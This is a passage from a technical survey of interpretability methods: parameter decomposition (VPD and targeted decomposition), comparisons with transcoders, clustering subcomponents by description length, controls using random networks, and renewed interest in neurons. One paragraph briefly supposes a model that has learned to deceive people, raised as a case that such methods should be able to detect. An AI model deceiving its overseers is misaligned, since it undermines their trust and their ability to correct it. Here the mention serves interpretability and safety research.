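| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones randomly masked | 2.84 | 26.9% |
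| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows that the differences in loss are larger than they look. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one comparable figure, which is 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents at a single layer. VPD replaced all the layers at once, but in a far smaller model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

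Adversarial masks do much more damage, and the damage grows with the number of steps the adversary may take:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 after setting all the weight matrices to zero. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. An adversary that changes only subcomponents labeled unimportant can therefore make the model's predictions worse than guessing uniformly, given 160 steps.

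It is hard to say how serious this is, because nobody knows how robust a correct decomposition should be. The team suggests that, in practice, a decomposition should survive the removals people are likely to try, but still thinks much more robustness is possible. The adversarial loss clearly helps, since without it the adversary could find masks that made the results worse than random.

### Comparison with transcoders

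The obvious alternatives are transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The team trained ordinary per-layer transcoders and cross-layer ones, whose latents can also write directly to later layers. The team then replaced all four of the model's MLP layers with transcoders at once.

At the same level of sparsity, VPD raised the model's loss less than either kind of transcoder did. This held whether sparsity was measured by active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP output or active parameters. But the test measures the model's final output, which VPD was trained to match, while these transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations.

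To make the comparison fairer, the team also trained transcoders on the final output. They did this in three ways. Each transcoder could receive activations from the intact model, or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, or they could replace only one layer at a time. For the per-layer transcoders, the increases in loss were:

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
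|---|---|---|
| Trained on intact activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on intact activations |
| Trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained in but did much worse under other conditions. A transcoder that had copied its MLP layer would do about equally well in all three tests. The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for each other's errors, which supports the long-standing worry that a replacement can give the right output through a different computation. VPD's masked matrices stay inside the original architecture, so they are less able to substitute a different computation.

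VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens of text and the transcoders on 500 million, a difference that favored VPD. Training the transcoders on more text might have narrowed the gap, though it wouldn't obviously have made them less dependent on their training conditions.

To compare how easy VPD's subcomponents and transcoder latents are to interpret, the team gave a language model several passages on which a subcomponent or latent was active and one on which it wasn't, and had it pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, and better than latents trained on the final output. The team first discarded importances below 0.1, which improved VPD's scores a lot. Discarding them barely affected the decomposed model's loss, so the cutoff seems reasonable.

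VPD did clearly better than transcoders on feature splitting. The team ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). Sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, regardless of how many they had.

They also compared output directions between small and large dictionaries. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. This is weaker evidence than the constant number of subcomponents, because VPD's directions differ a lot from run to run and a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit.

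### Looking back one token with several heads

Attention layers have been difficult for transcoders and sparse autoencoders, partly because several heads may perform one computation together. A subcomponent of an attention matrix can have weights in every head, so VPD doesn't have to assign the computation to a single head.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model attends to the previous token. Once the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, the score that a head gives an earlier position is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query and a key subcomponent:

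(V_q·a)(U_q·R U_k)(V_k·b).

Here a and b are the activations at the current and earlier positions, and V_q and V_k are the directions that the two subcomponents read. U_q and U_k are the parts of their output vectors that belong to this head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The first and last factors depend on the text, but the middle one depends only on the weights and the distance. Layer 1, the second of the four layers, has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which gives 720 pairs.

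The team traced the behavior in four steps:

1. They measured where each head attends. One head in layer 1 gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but several others also gave it a substantial share.
2. They looked at the largest subcomponents. The largest query subcomponent was important on 96.7% of tokens and the largest key subcomponent on 99.8%. Both had weights in several heads.
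3. They calculated the middle factor for this pair at different distances. It was strongest for the most recent tokens and weak or negative for more distant ones, and this was true in several heads.
4. They removed the query subcomponent. Attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made almost no difference.

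This is strong evidence that one pair of subcomponents controls a behavior spread over several heads. Why the model uses several heads is less clear. The heads seem to read mostly different parts of the activations, which would let the model carry forward more information than one head could, but the differences from random matrices were small.

The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that is important on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. A researcher who analyzed whole heads would see several that each do a mixture of things, whereas the subcomponents separate the two behaviors.

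### How the model predicts "her"

To follow a computation through the whole model, the team used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Even a short sentence involves hundreds of subcomponents, so the team searched for a smaller set that was enough for this prediction while they applied random and adversarial masks to the rest. The search left 150 subcomponents.

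They then estimated how strongly each subcomponent affects the later ones. For a source with activation a and importance g, the estimate is a × g × the derivative of the target's activation with respect to a. They blocked the derivative from passing through any other subcomponent, so it measured only direct effects. Two paths contributed most to "her".

The first path carries the information that a princess is female:

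1. At "princess", two subcomponents of the first MLP layer become active one after the other. The second of these responds to female names and text about women, but also to some unrelated contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.
2. In the last attention layer, a value subcomponent picks up this signal at "princess", and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". The query and key involved are active on almost every token, so this seems to be another case of looking back one token.
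3. The output subcomponent raises the probability of "her". When the team removed it from the original model, the top prediction changed to "his".

The second path starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer that respond to verbs activate another verb subcomponent in the third MLP layer. This later subcomponent depends on context, so in "I'd like to do something like this" it is important on the first "like", which is a verb, but not on the second. It activates a subcomponent that makes a pronoun more likely.

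It is tempting to think that these two paths are the whole story. When the team searched without random or adversarial masks, they found just six subcomponents, almost exactly those in the two paths. The following table compares the two sets by the probability they give to "her":

| Subcomponents kept | Others absent | Others randomly masked | Others adversarially masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
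| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, and they even work for "The lady lost her crown". But an adversary can destroy the prediction using the subcomponents they leave out, so those can't all be irrelevant. Searching with random masks but no adversary gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which an adversary could break in the same way.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which usually identified them without an adversary. I find this plausible, though the evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model. The larger set isn't complete either, since an adversary limited to four steps still lowered the probability from nearly 1 to 0.443.

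For "The prince lost his crown", the team found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. These included the path from the verb but not the one for femaleness. A small set of six was again enough for the model to predict "his" without the rest, and the model also predicted "his" when the team ran the princess sentence with only those six. The model may therefore predict "his" by default unless there is evidence for another word.

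### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent is a separate part, changing it should change one behavior and leave the others alone. The team tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted the model to complete them all as surprised faces, like ":o". They couldn't just make "o" follow every colon, because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They chose one, with output vector U and input vector V, and replaced U with a vector that makes the model predict "o":

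W′ = W − (U + αe)Vᵀ.

Here e is a unit vector in the direction that the final layer maps to "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the sign of V·x, which is negative when this subcomponent is active. The edited model predicted surprised faces without further training.

For comparison, the team trained small adjustments to the same matrix with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. With 10 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it caused less in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning but acknowledges a remaining gap.

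So the manual edit isn't yet a better tool than LoRA. The team also chose the task because the model seemed to have subcomponents just for emoticons, and most behaviors probably won't be so easy to isolate. The edit does show that they understood the subcomponent well enough to predict the effect of changing it. It also needed no labeled examples, and the examples used for LoRA came from the places where this subcomponent was important.

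### Cost, limits and an objection

Decomposing even this small model took a lot of computation. Judging by its dimensions, the importance predictor has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the predictor alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. This estimate excludes the adversary's extra runs through the model.

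Bushnaq and colleagues announced that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but in their paper they expect larger models to reveal new problems. Several settings also need tuning for each model, especially the importance penalty and the two learning rates.

The arrows in a circuit show how much one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but not what function connects them, so one can't calculate the model's output from the diagram. The derivatives can also be misleading, as in APD, because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. The team has begun to study how subcomponents interact inside MLP neurons. Early results suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but the team doesn't consider them definitive.

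They also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Rank and frequency are stand-ins, and VPD minimizes the description length of the parameters in use, which isn't the same as that of the computation.

A more basic objection, from a reader of the announcement, is that the method seems to depend on each part mattering for only a few tokens, but the circuits most worth finding may be active much more often. If a model had learned to deceive people, for example, the circuits responsible might be active on a large share of tokens.

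Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find parts that are active nearly everywhere, such as the pair for looking back one token. They said VPD would have trouble if a layer had many circuits that were all active on every token. In theory, it should be able to separate circuits that are active often but not always, unless they are always active together, but the researchers didn't know how well this would work in practice.

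This answers only part of the objection. The pair for looking back one token shows that VPD can find a single constant behavior, but the reader's example could require separating several frequent ones. A model with known circuits that are active at different frequencies would be a good test.

### Decomposing only what one wants to explain

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) presents a method that reduces computation by decomposing only the parts of a network that matter for a chosen set of inputs. The simplest approach is to train on those inputs alone, as in the earlier decomposition of GPT-2 small on two sentences, but this does not constrain how the pieces behave on other inputs, so removing them can damage unrelated abilities.

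Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on the chosen inputs and ordinary text at the same time. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the output while an adversary removes the Δ-components. On ordinary text, the Δ-components stay intact. Everything not needed for the chosen inputs can then remain in Δ, undecomposed.

They extracted the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tested, including English, the divergence was at least 2.

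They also applied the method to a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters. The model had memorized two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents for the two phrases. Removing those specific to one phrase stopped the model from completing it and barely changed the model's predictions on other text. Subcomponents found by training the decomposition on only the two phrases all had heavy side effects when removed.

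Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions barely changed on most other tokens. They tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they did not select the result from a larger set of attempts. The swap is better evidence than the emoticon edit that a subcomponent's input and output directions have the roles they appear to have, because training did not reward successful swaps.

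But short memorized phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder. Models sometimes have several mechanisms that can do the same job. The decomposition might find one of them and leave the others in Δ, so editing that one could leave the knowledge intact.

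## Grouping small components into larger ones

SPD and VPD both return a long list of small subcomponents, which then have to be grouped. The modularity projects had the same problem with neurons. Any mechanism that has a rank above one or spans several layers consists of several subcomponents. Trying every grouping is infeasible, since ten subcomponents can be grouped in 115,975 ways and VPD found 9,972 subcomponents in a small language model.

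Some subcomponents are meaningful only as a group. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that are all active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out that these subcomponents don't have to line up with any particular axes, because only their sum matters. They left a general procedure for finding such groups to future work.

### Description length as a rule for grouping

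VPD includes such a procedure. It uses nearly the same cost as APD, the number of bits needed to describe which components the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues first round every importance above 0.01 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. A group counts as important on a token if any of its members does. If there are k groups, and group i contains rᵢ subcomponents and is important on sᵢ tokens, the total cost is

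L = Σ sᵢ (log₂k + αrᵢ).

The first term applies to a reader who wants to follow the network over a whole dataset. This reader can get the full list of components once, and then needs only log₂k bits to identify a component each time it is used. The second term applies to a reader who wants to understand a single token and so needs the weights themselves, which are more numerous in groups with more subcomponents. The parameter α sets how much the second reader's needs count.

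Take four subcomponents. A and B are important on the same 10 tokens. C and D are each important on 10 other tokens, 5 of which they share. With α = 1 and every piece in its own group, A and B cost 10 × (log₂4 + 1) = 30 each. As one group they cost 10 × (log₂3 + 2) ≈ 35.8, instead of 60. The shorter list also makes C and D cheaper to name. These are the total costs:

| Grouping | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
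|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 84 | 120 | 240 |
| A with B, C and D separate | 51.5 | 87.5 | 207.5 |
| A with B, C with D | 30 | 75 | 225 |
| All four together | 10 | 100 | 400 |

A and B belong in the same group at every α because the network always uses them together. A group containing C and D would be important on 15 tokens, but on 10 of those the network needs only one of them. Merging them still shortens the description at α = 1, but not at α = 4. At α = 0.1, the shortest description puts all the components in one group.

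For two single subcomponents that are important equally often, merging lowers the cost if

α < [c/(1 − c)] × ½ log₂k,

where c is the share of one's tokens on which the other is important too. (This assumes that k is large.) With 9,972 groups, ½ log₂k is about 6.6. Setting α to 6.6 therefore merges pieces that share more than half of their tokens, and setting it to 60 requires an overlap of about 90%. Researchers can decide how much overlap they want and calculate α from that.

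### The merging procedure

The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. For each pair it calculates the change in total cost,

ΔL = (S − sᵢ − sⱼ) log₂[(k − 1)/k] + u log₂(k − 1) − (sᵢ + sⱼ) log₂k + α[u(rᵢ + rⱼ) − sᵢrᵢ − sⱼrⱼ],

where S is the sum of all the sᵢ, and u is the number of tokens on which at least one of the two groups is important. (Bushnaq and colleagues write u as sᵢⱼ, which elsewhere in their paper counts the tokens on which both are important.) The first term is the saving from having a shorter list, the next two are the change in the cost of naming the merged groups, and the last is the change in the cost of their contents.

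Always merging the lowest-cost pair could lead to a poor grouping that no single further merger improves. The algorithm therefore ranks the pairs from lowest to highest cost and picks one at random, with each pair about 18% less likely to be picked than the one before it. The five lowest-cost pairs together have a 63% chance of being picked. Merging continues until only one group is left, and the researchers go back to the point where further mergers stopped lowering the cost.

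This partly solves the old problem of choosing the number of groups. Filan and colleagues had fixed the number of clusters at 12, and the logarithmic rule of 2024 gave its lowest score when the whole network was one module. Here the number of groups follows from α, and one big group scores poorly unless α is small. But researchers still have to choose α, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully.

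### Why the clusters saw little use

The analyses rarely used the clusters, because most subcomponents were easy enough to interpret individually. For example, the circuits for "her" and "his" are made of single subcomponents.

The clustering can also miss circuits that span several tokens, because it only compares importances on the same token, while attention moves information between tokens. For example, the subcomponents of the induction head that SPD found in a small transformer are mainly active on three different tokens, so clustering by token would probably split this one circuit into at least three groups.

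Grouping after training causes another problem. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other on some input, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one changes the output. If they were grouped into one component, it would be unimportant on that input. But VPD's adversary can remove them separately, so both have to count as important. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training, though they don't know whether this matters much in practice.

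They also compared decompositions from different random seeds. The average similarity between best matches was 0.28 for single subcomponents and 0.32 for whole components, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the runs had mostly found the same large components and split them differently, grouping should have raised the similarity more. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because a better α might have given better groups.

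### Clustering by correlated importance

In 2026, *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposed a different way to group SPD's subcomponents. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the importances of each pair of subcomponents across many inputs. This number is 1 if the two always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
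2. Treat the subcomponents as the nodes of a graph and use the correlations to link them, even when they are in different layers.
3. Divide the graph by spectral clustering.

On synthetic models with known circuits, the method recovered the correct groups. In small language models, it found clusters that span several layers. The texts that most strongly activated these clusters suggested that each had a consistent function, such as tracking the important people or things in a text, or handling verb tenses. The paper presents the clusters as hypotheses for causal tests. That seems right, because a cluster's top examples can look coherent even when the cluster also does other things.

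Correlation and description length can disagree completely about pieces that are nearly always active. In VPD's decomposition, the query and key subcomponents that together direct attention to recent tokens are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. If importance is either 0 or 1, their correlation is at most about 0.24, because the key's importance hardly varies. The description-length rule would start by merging them at any α below about 350, even if they were unrelated. These two subcomponents do work together, but neither the correlation nor the α threshold shows this.

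The algorithm is the same one that two earlier projects applied to neurons:

| Project | Units | What links two units |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's team, 2021 | neurons | correlated derivatives, coactivation or mutual information |
| Filan and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | neurons | the weight of the connection between them |
| *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, 2026 | rank-one subcomponents | correlated importance |

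Coactivation is the closest of these to correlated importance, but a neuron can be active without affecting the output, and importance is meant to measure whether the output depends on a subcomponent. The choice of units matters even more. Clustering neurons puts each one in a single group, so it can't separate two mechanisms that use the same neurons, whereas subcomponents that share neurons can go into different groups. All three projects use spectral clustering, but it is a standard tool, so this isn't evidence that the later work came from the earlier work.

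### Choosing a group by choosing inputs

Targeted parameter decomposition (2026) avoids clustering. The researcher chooses some inputs, and the method decomposes only the parts of the network that matter for those inputs, which form the group. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on the network with 100 functions. When they chose three of the inputs, the method found exactly the three matching subcomponents of the MLP's input matrix. It converged in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

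They also tested whether the groups for separate tasks combine as they should. They decomposed the four-layer language model for "import numpy as", for "import pandas as", and for both phrases at once. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 18 matched only the numpy group, 19 matched only the pandas group, 32 matched both, and eight had no strong match. The joint group was therefore mostly the union of the two separate groups.

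However, the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 subcomponents on these two phrases. One reason the targeted method uses fewer is that it can merge subcomponents as a side effect. Suppose that whenever two subcomponents U₁V₁ᵀ and U₂V₂ᵀ are active on the chosen inputs, the activation's inner product with V₁ is always a and its inner product with V₂ is always b. Their joint output is then always aU₁ + bU₂, which a single rank-one subcomponent can produce. With broader data, the two values would vary independently, and the method would need both subcomponents. The choice of inputs therefore affects how coarse the parts are, much as α does in VPD's clustering.

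On text other than CSS, the CSS-only submodel tends to repeat one word, "the" in English and "count" in Python. But Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't remove the full model's ability to predict CSS by deleting all of the submodel's subcomponents, because many are also active in other contexts. They had to look for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it mainly damages predictions on CSS.

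A group can also be missing parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy its input in either of two attention layers, so that each layer was a backup for the other. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. To look for backups elsewhere, they removed subcomponents both from the full model and from the extracted circuit. If removing a subcomponent does damage only in the circuit, the full model probably has a backup. They found preliminary signs of backups for CSS but not for the Python phrases in the larger model. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it can't rule out other backups.

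### Used together or interacting

These groups don't have to be modules in the 2022 sense, which depends on interaction. Bushnaq and colleagues now call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. This definition depends on when the network uses its parts, not on how much they interact.

The 2022 team's example of a network that counts ducks and shadows separately shows the difference. If shadows appear in exactly the pictures that contain ducks, the subcomponents for the two jobs are important on the same inputs. Their correlation is 1, and the description-length rule merges them at any α, even though changing the duck count has no effect on the shadow count. More varied pictures, such as ducks without shadows on a cloudy day, would separate the two jobs, but no dataset is varied enough to rule out every such coincidence.

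Parts can also interact without being important on the same tokens. In VPD's language model, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be", and one key subcomponent is active on words like "there" and "it" that often come before them. The two interact on "there is", because the attention from "is" to "there" depends on the product of what they compute. But the query subcomponent is important at "is" and the key subcomponent at "there", so clustering by token gives no basis for grouping them.

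Use and interaction may still be connected. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that subcomponents which interacted a lot would be hard to make removable in every combination. If subcomponent B's effect on the output depends on subcomponent A, removing A changes the output, so A has to be important wherever that effect matters. Training subcomponents to be removable could therefore discourage unnecessary interactions. But two subcomponents would not necessarily interact just because the network uses them on the same inputs.

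Evidence from neuron clusters suggests that reducing interaction between parts of a network doesn't necessarily make them more specialized. A project by fellows of MATS, a training program for AI safety research, found that the clusters in ordinary trained networks were highly entangled, so the fellows trained networks with a loss that discourages interaction between clusters. The resulting networks had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialized for particular tasks.

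### Levels and interfaces

The 2022 team also asked whether modules contain smaller modules. VPD's merging procedure always produces a hierarchy because it forms each group from two smaller ones. It would do so even if the subcomponents were important at random, so the hierarchy alone isn't evidence about the network's structure. Bushnaq and colleagues keep only the level with the lowest cost. Running the procedure again with a smaller α gives larger groups, but these may split the earlier groups, because α affects which pairs merge first.

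Much less is known about interfaces, the variables that one group passes to another. The cost function has no term for them, so its value is the same whether two groups exchange one number or a hundred, provided that the groups' sizes and the tokens on which they are important are the same. The logarithmic rule of 2024 counted these links, but VPD's clustering doesn't use it.

Researchers can study links between components directly, because a rank-one piece reads along one direction and writes along another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small with a related method that divided 72 weight matrices into 442,368 components. It examined a well-known circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analysis found connections between components in different attention heads, and an intervention gave causal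 evidence for the mechanism. Some mechanisms may still need a finer decomposition. Earlier work had already identified which heads take part, so the study tested a known group and did not search for new ones.

However, the directions alone can be misleading. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that connections between directions are hard to interpret when the directions overlap. In the three-feature network, the directions alone suggest that every feature affects every output, but ReLU removes this interference when only one feature is present.

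A better test of whether VPD's groups are modules would measure how much subcomponents influence each other on real text, both within groups and between them. It would compare VPD's groups with random groups matched for size and for how often their members are important, much as Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with shuffled ones. If influence were no more concentrated within VPD's groups than within the random ones, VPD's groups wouldn't be modules, though they would still be useful as lists of subcomponents that are important at the same time.

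## Whether these methods find modularity or assume it

The 2022 team wanted to know whether networks are modular, but VPD assumes they are. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network needs only some of its mechanisms for any one input, or at least relies on some more than others, since otherwise there would be no parts to separate. They hope that good parameter components are the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires first accepting the philosophical claim that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

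VPD returns thousands of rarely used pieces, but its training rewards such pieces, so its output alone can't count as evidence of modularity. Judging whether the network is modular also requires knowing what VPD would return for a network without parts.

### Separate parts and parts used separately

A network can be modular in the 2022 sense, which depends on how its parts interact, without being modular in VPD's sense, which depends on when the network uses them. The reverse is also possible.

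Suppose a network receives the positions of two objects on a map, each as two coordinates, and rotates both by 45 degrees around the origin. No weight connects one object to the other. In the 2022 sense, this network is as modular as two groups can be, with a Q-score of 0.5. Each rotation has rank two, so a decomposition into rank-one pieces needs at least four. All of them are important on almost every input, because the network almost always uses all of its weights. VPD's clustering rule would therefore merge them into a single component that contains both rotations.

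The three-feature network is close to the opposite case. Its best division into groups has a Q-score of only 0.21 and groups features 2 and 3 with the second hidden neuron. Yet when only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's column of the weight matrix.

If two parts of a network hardly interact, one can change the first without checking the second. A network that uses few parts at a time leaves fewer parts to examine when explaining a single output. VPD is designed to find parts that are used sparsely in this way, but finding them doesn't establish that they hardly interact.

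### What a sparsity penalty can produce by itself

A decomposition can be sparse without revealing anything about the network, as in the false solution from the discussion of APD, where unrelated specialist networks produce all the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version with one component for each training text, a giant lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network. Requiring the components to sum to the real weights doesn't exclude this table, because a leftover component can always make up the difference. The test that components must survive ablation in any combination does exclude it.

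A small change to the three-feature network shows that this test can give a negative result. Reverse the third arrow, so that w₃ = (1/2, √3/2). The network now works badly. When only feature 1 is present, it outputs (1, 0, 0.5) instead of (1, 0, 0), because the first and third arrows no longer point away from each other and ReLU has nothing to remove. The third column therefore affects the output and counts as important, even though feature 3 is absent. For one feature at a time, the two networks compare as follows:

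| | Original network | Third arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-score of the best division | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SAE directions needed to describe the hidden activations | 1 | 1 |
| Columns of W needed, on average | 1 | 2.33 |
| Rows of W needed, on average | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The networks have the same Q-score because no weight has changed in size. The sparsity of an SAE's description doesn't distinguish them either, because the activations still lie along three directions, one per feature. That sparsity comes from the data and would occur for almost any W. But splitting the weights by columns is now worse than splitting them by rows, so there is no longer a reason for a parameter decomposition to use one piece per feature.

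However, a decomposition can pass this test even when the sparse use of its pieces comes entirely from the data. Suppose the network had a separate output matrix and we decomposed only W. Each feature would then need only its own column, whatever the numbers in W were, because an absent feature multiplies its column by zero. The pieces would still sum to W and pass every ablation test. Something similar could happen in the first layer of a language model, which reads vectors that depend largely on a single token.

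VPD's decomposition also doesn't fully pass its own test, because a strong enough adversary can ruin the output by removing only pieces that are supposed to be unimportant. The claim that VPD finds real parts rests on this test, and nobody knows how well a decomposition must do on it to support that claim.

### Random and shuffled networks

A direct way to separate the method's contribution from the network's is to apply the method to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, and the results are troubling. They first published their comparison as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and later gave it the more precise title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

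SAEs may still find different things in trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues had found that the latents from a network with shuffled weights made little sense unless they responded to single tokens. A random network still turns different tokens into different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for a word such as "the", which an automated judge can easily describe. A good score therefore shows that a latent is easy to describe, but doesn't show that training created it.

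The same caution applies to VPD's interpretability scores. They come from asking a language model to pick out the odd passage, and pieces that respond to single tokens would probably score well even if the network had learned nothing.

Causal tests may not avoid the problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit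 alternatives. They also ask whether the data could ever single out one explanation, which matters a lot for a method whose pieces are not unique.

The clustering researchers of 2020 and 2021 compared each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues list comparison runs that vary the random seed, the number of subcomponents and the losses, including a run without the adversary, but they list none on a random or shuffled network. Their runs therefore show how the result depends on the method, but not how much it depends on parts the network learned in training.

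A freshly initialized language model would be a poor control because it usually gives nearly the same prediction for every text, so one could remove most of its weights without changing the output much, and it would look very sparse. Shuffling the weights of a trained model within each matrix would be fairer, because it preserves their sizes. One would also have to measure the error relative to the damage from removing everything. If the shuffled model then needed many more than VPD's 205 subcomponents per token for an equally good match, that would be evidence that VPD detects something learned. If it needed about as many, the figure of 205 would be little evidence of modularity.

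### Agreement between runs

If a network has one correct set of parts, a good method should find it from any random starting point. If different starting points give different parts, it is hard to claim that any one result is the network's true set of mechanisms. Getting the same parts every time wouldn't prove that they are real, though, since principal component analysis always gives the same axes and they are often meaningless.

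SAEs do poorly at learning the same features across training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports this as its main finding. The end-to-end SAEs of 2024 also learned different directions from different random seeds until Braun and colleagues trained them to match the model's later activations as well as its output.

VPD also finds different subcomponents when it is run with different seeds. The best-matching subcomponents from different seeds have an average similarity of 0.28. That is more than coincidence, since the best match among a thousand random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.12, but it is much too low to conclude that two runs found the same subcomponents.

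Some disagreement is harmless. For example, in the network that rotates positions, one can split each rotation into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, all of which describe the same rotation. But grouping VPD's subcomponents hardly raised the similarity, so harmless differences probably don't explain all of the disagreement. SPD did give consistent results on a toy model with a clear correct answer. So either VPD's training isn't good enough to find the right answer in a language model, or there is no single right answer.

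The number of pieces is more stable, since VPD used about the same number regardless of how many it had available. This is good evidence against feature splitting, but weaker evidence that the network has about that many parts. The losses penalize each important piece, so the same network with the same penalties might yield a similar total even if the individual pieces differ.

### The case for neurons in late 2026

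Neurons don't have these problems. The architecture determines what they are, so they are the same for every researcher and don't depend on a sparsity penalty. If they turned out to be easy to interpret, a dictionary's training objective couldn't be the reason.

The 2022 team considered moving away from neurons because some are polysemantic, and by 2024 Bushnaq's group had done so. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues traced sparse circuits through the neurons of language models, which gave researchers a reason to reconsider. Several researchers went further in the autumn, and two of the main publications came from Goodfire, which had released VPD in the spring.

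Cammarata's case starts with InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers had found the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a lack of space forces a network to combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds.

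Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of its strongest examples could look arbitrary to someone who hadn't watched it develop.

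The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and its percentages come from preliminary audits. Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and checked what one could predict from it:

- A judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
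- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, measured against the most that a simulation could repair.
- Text written to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

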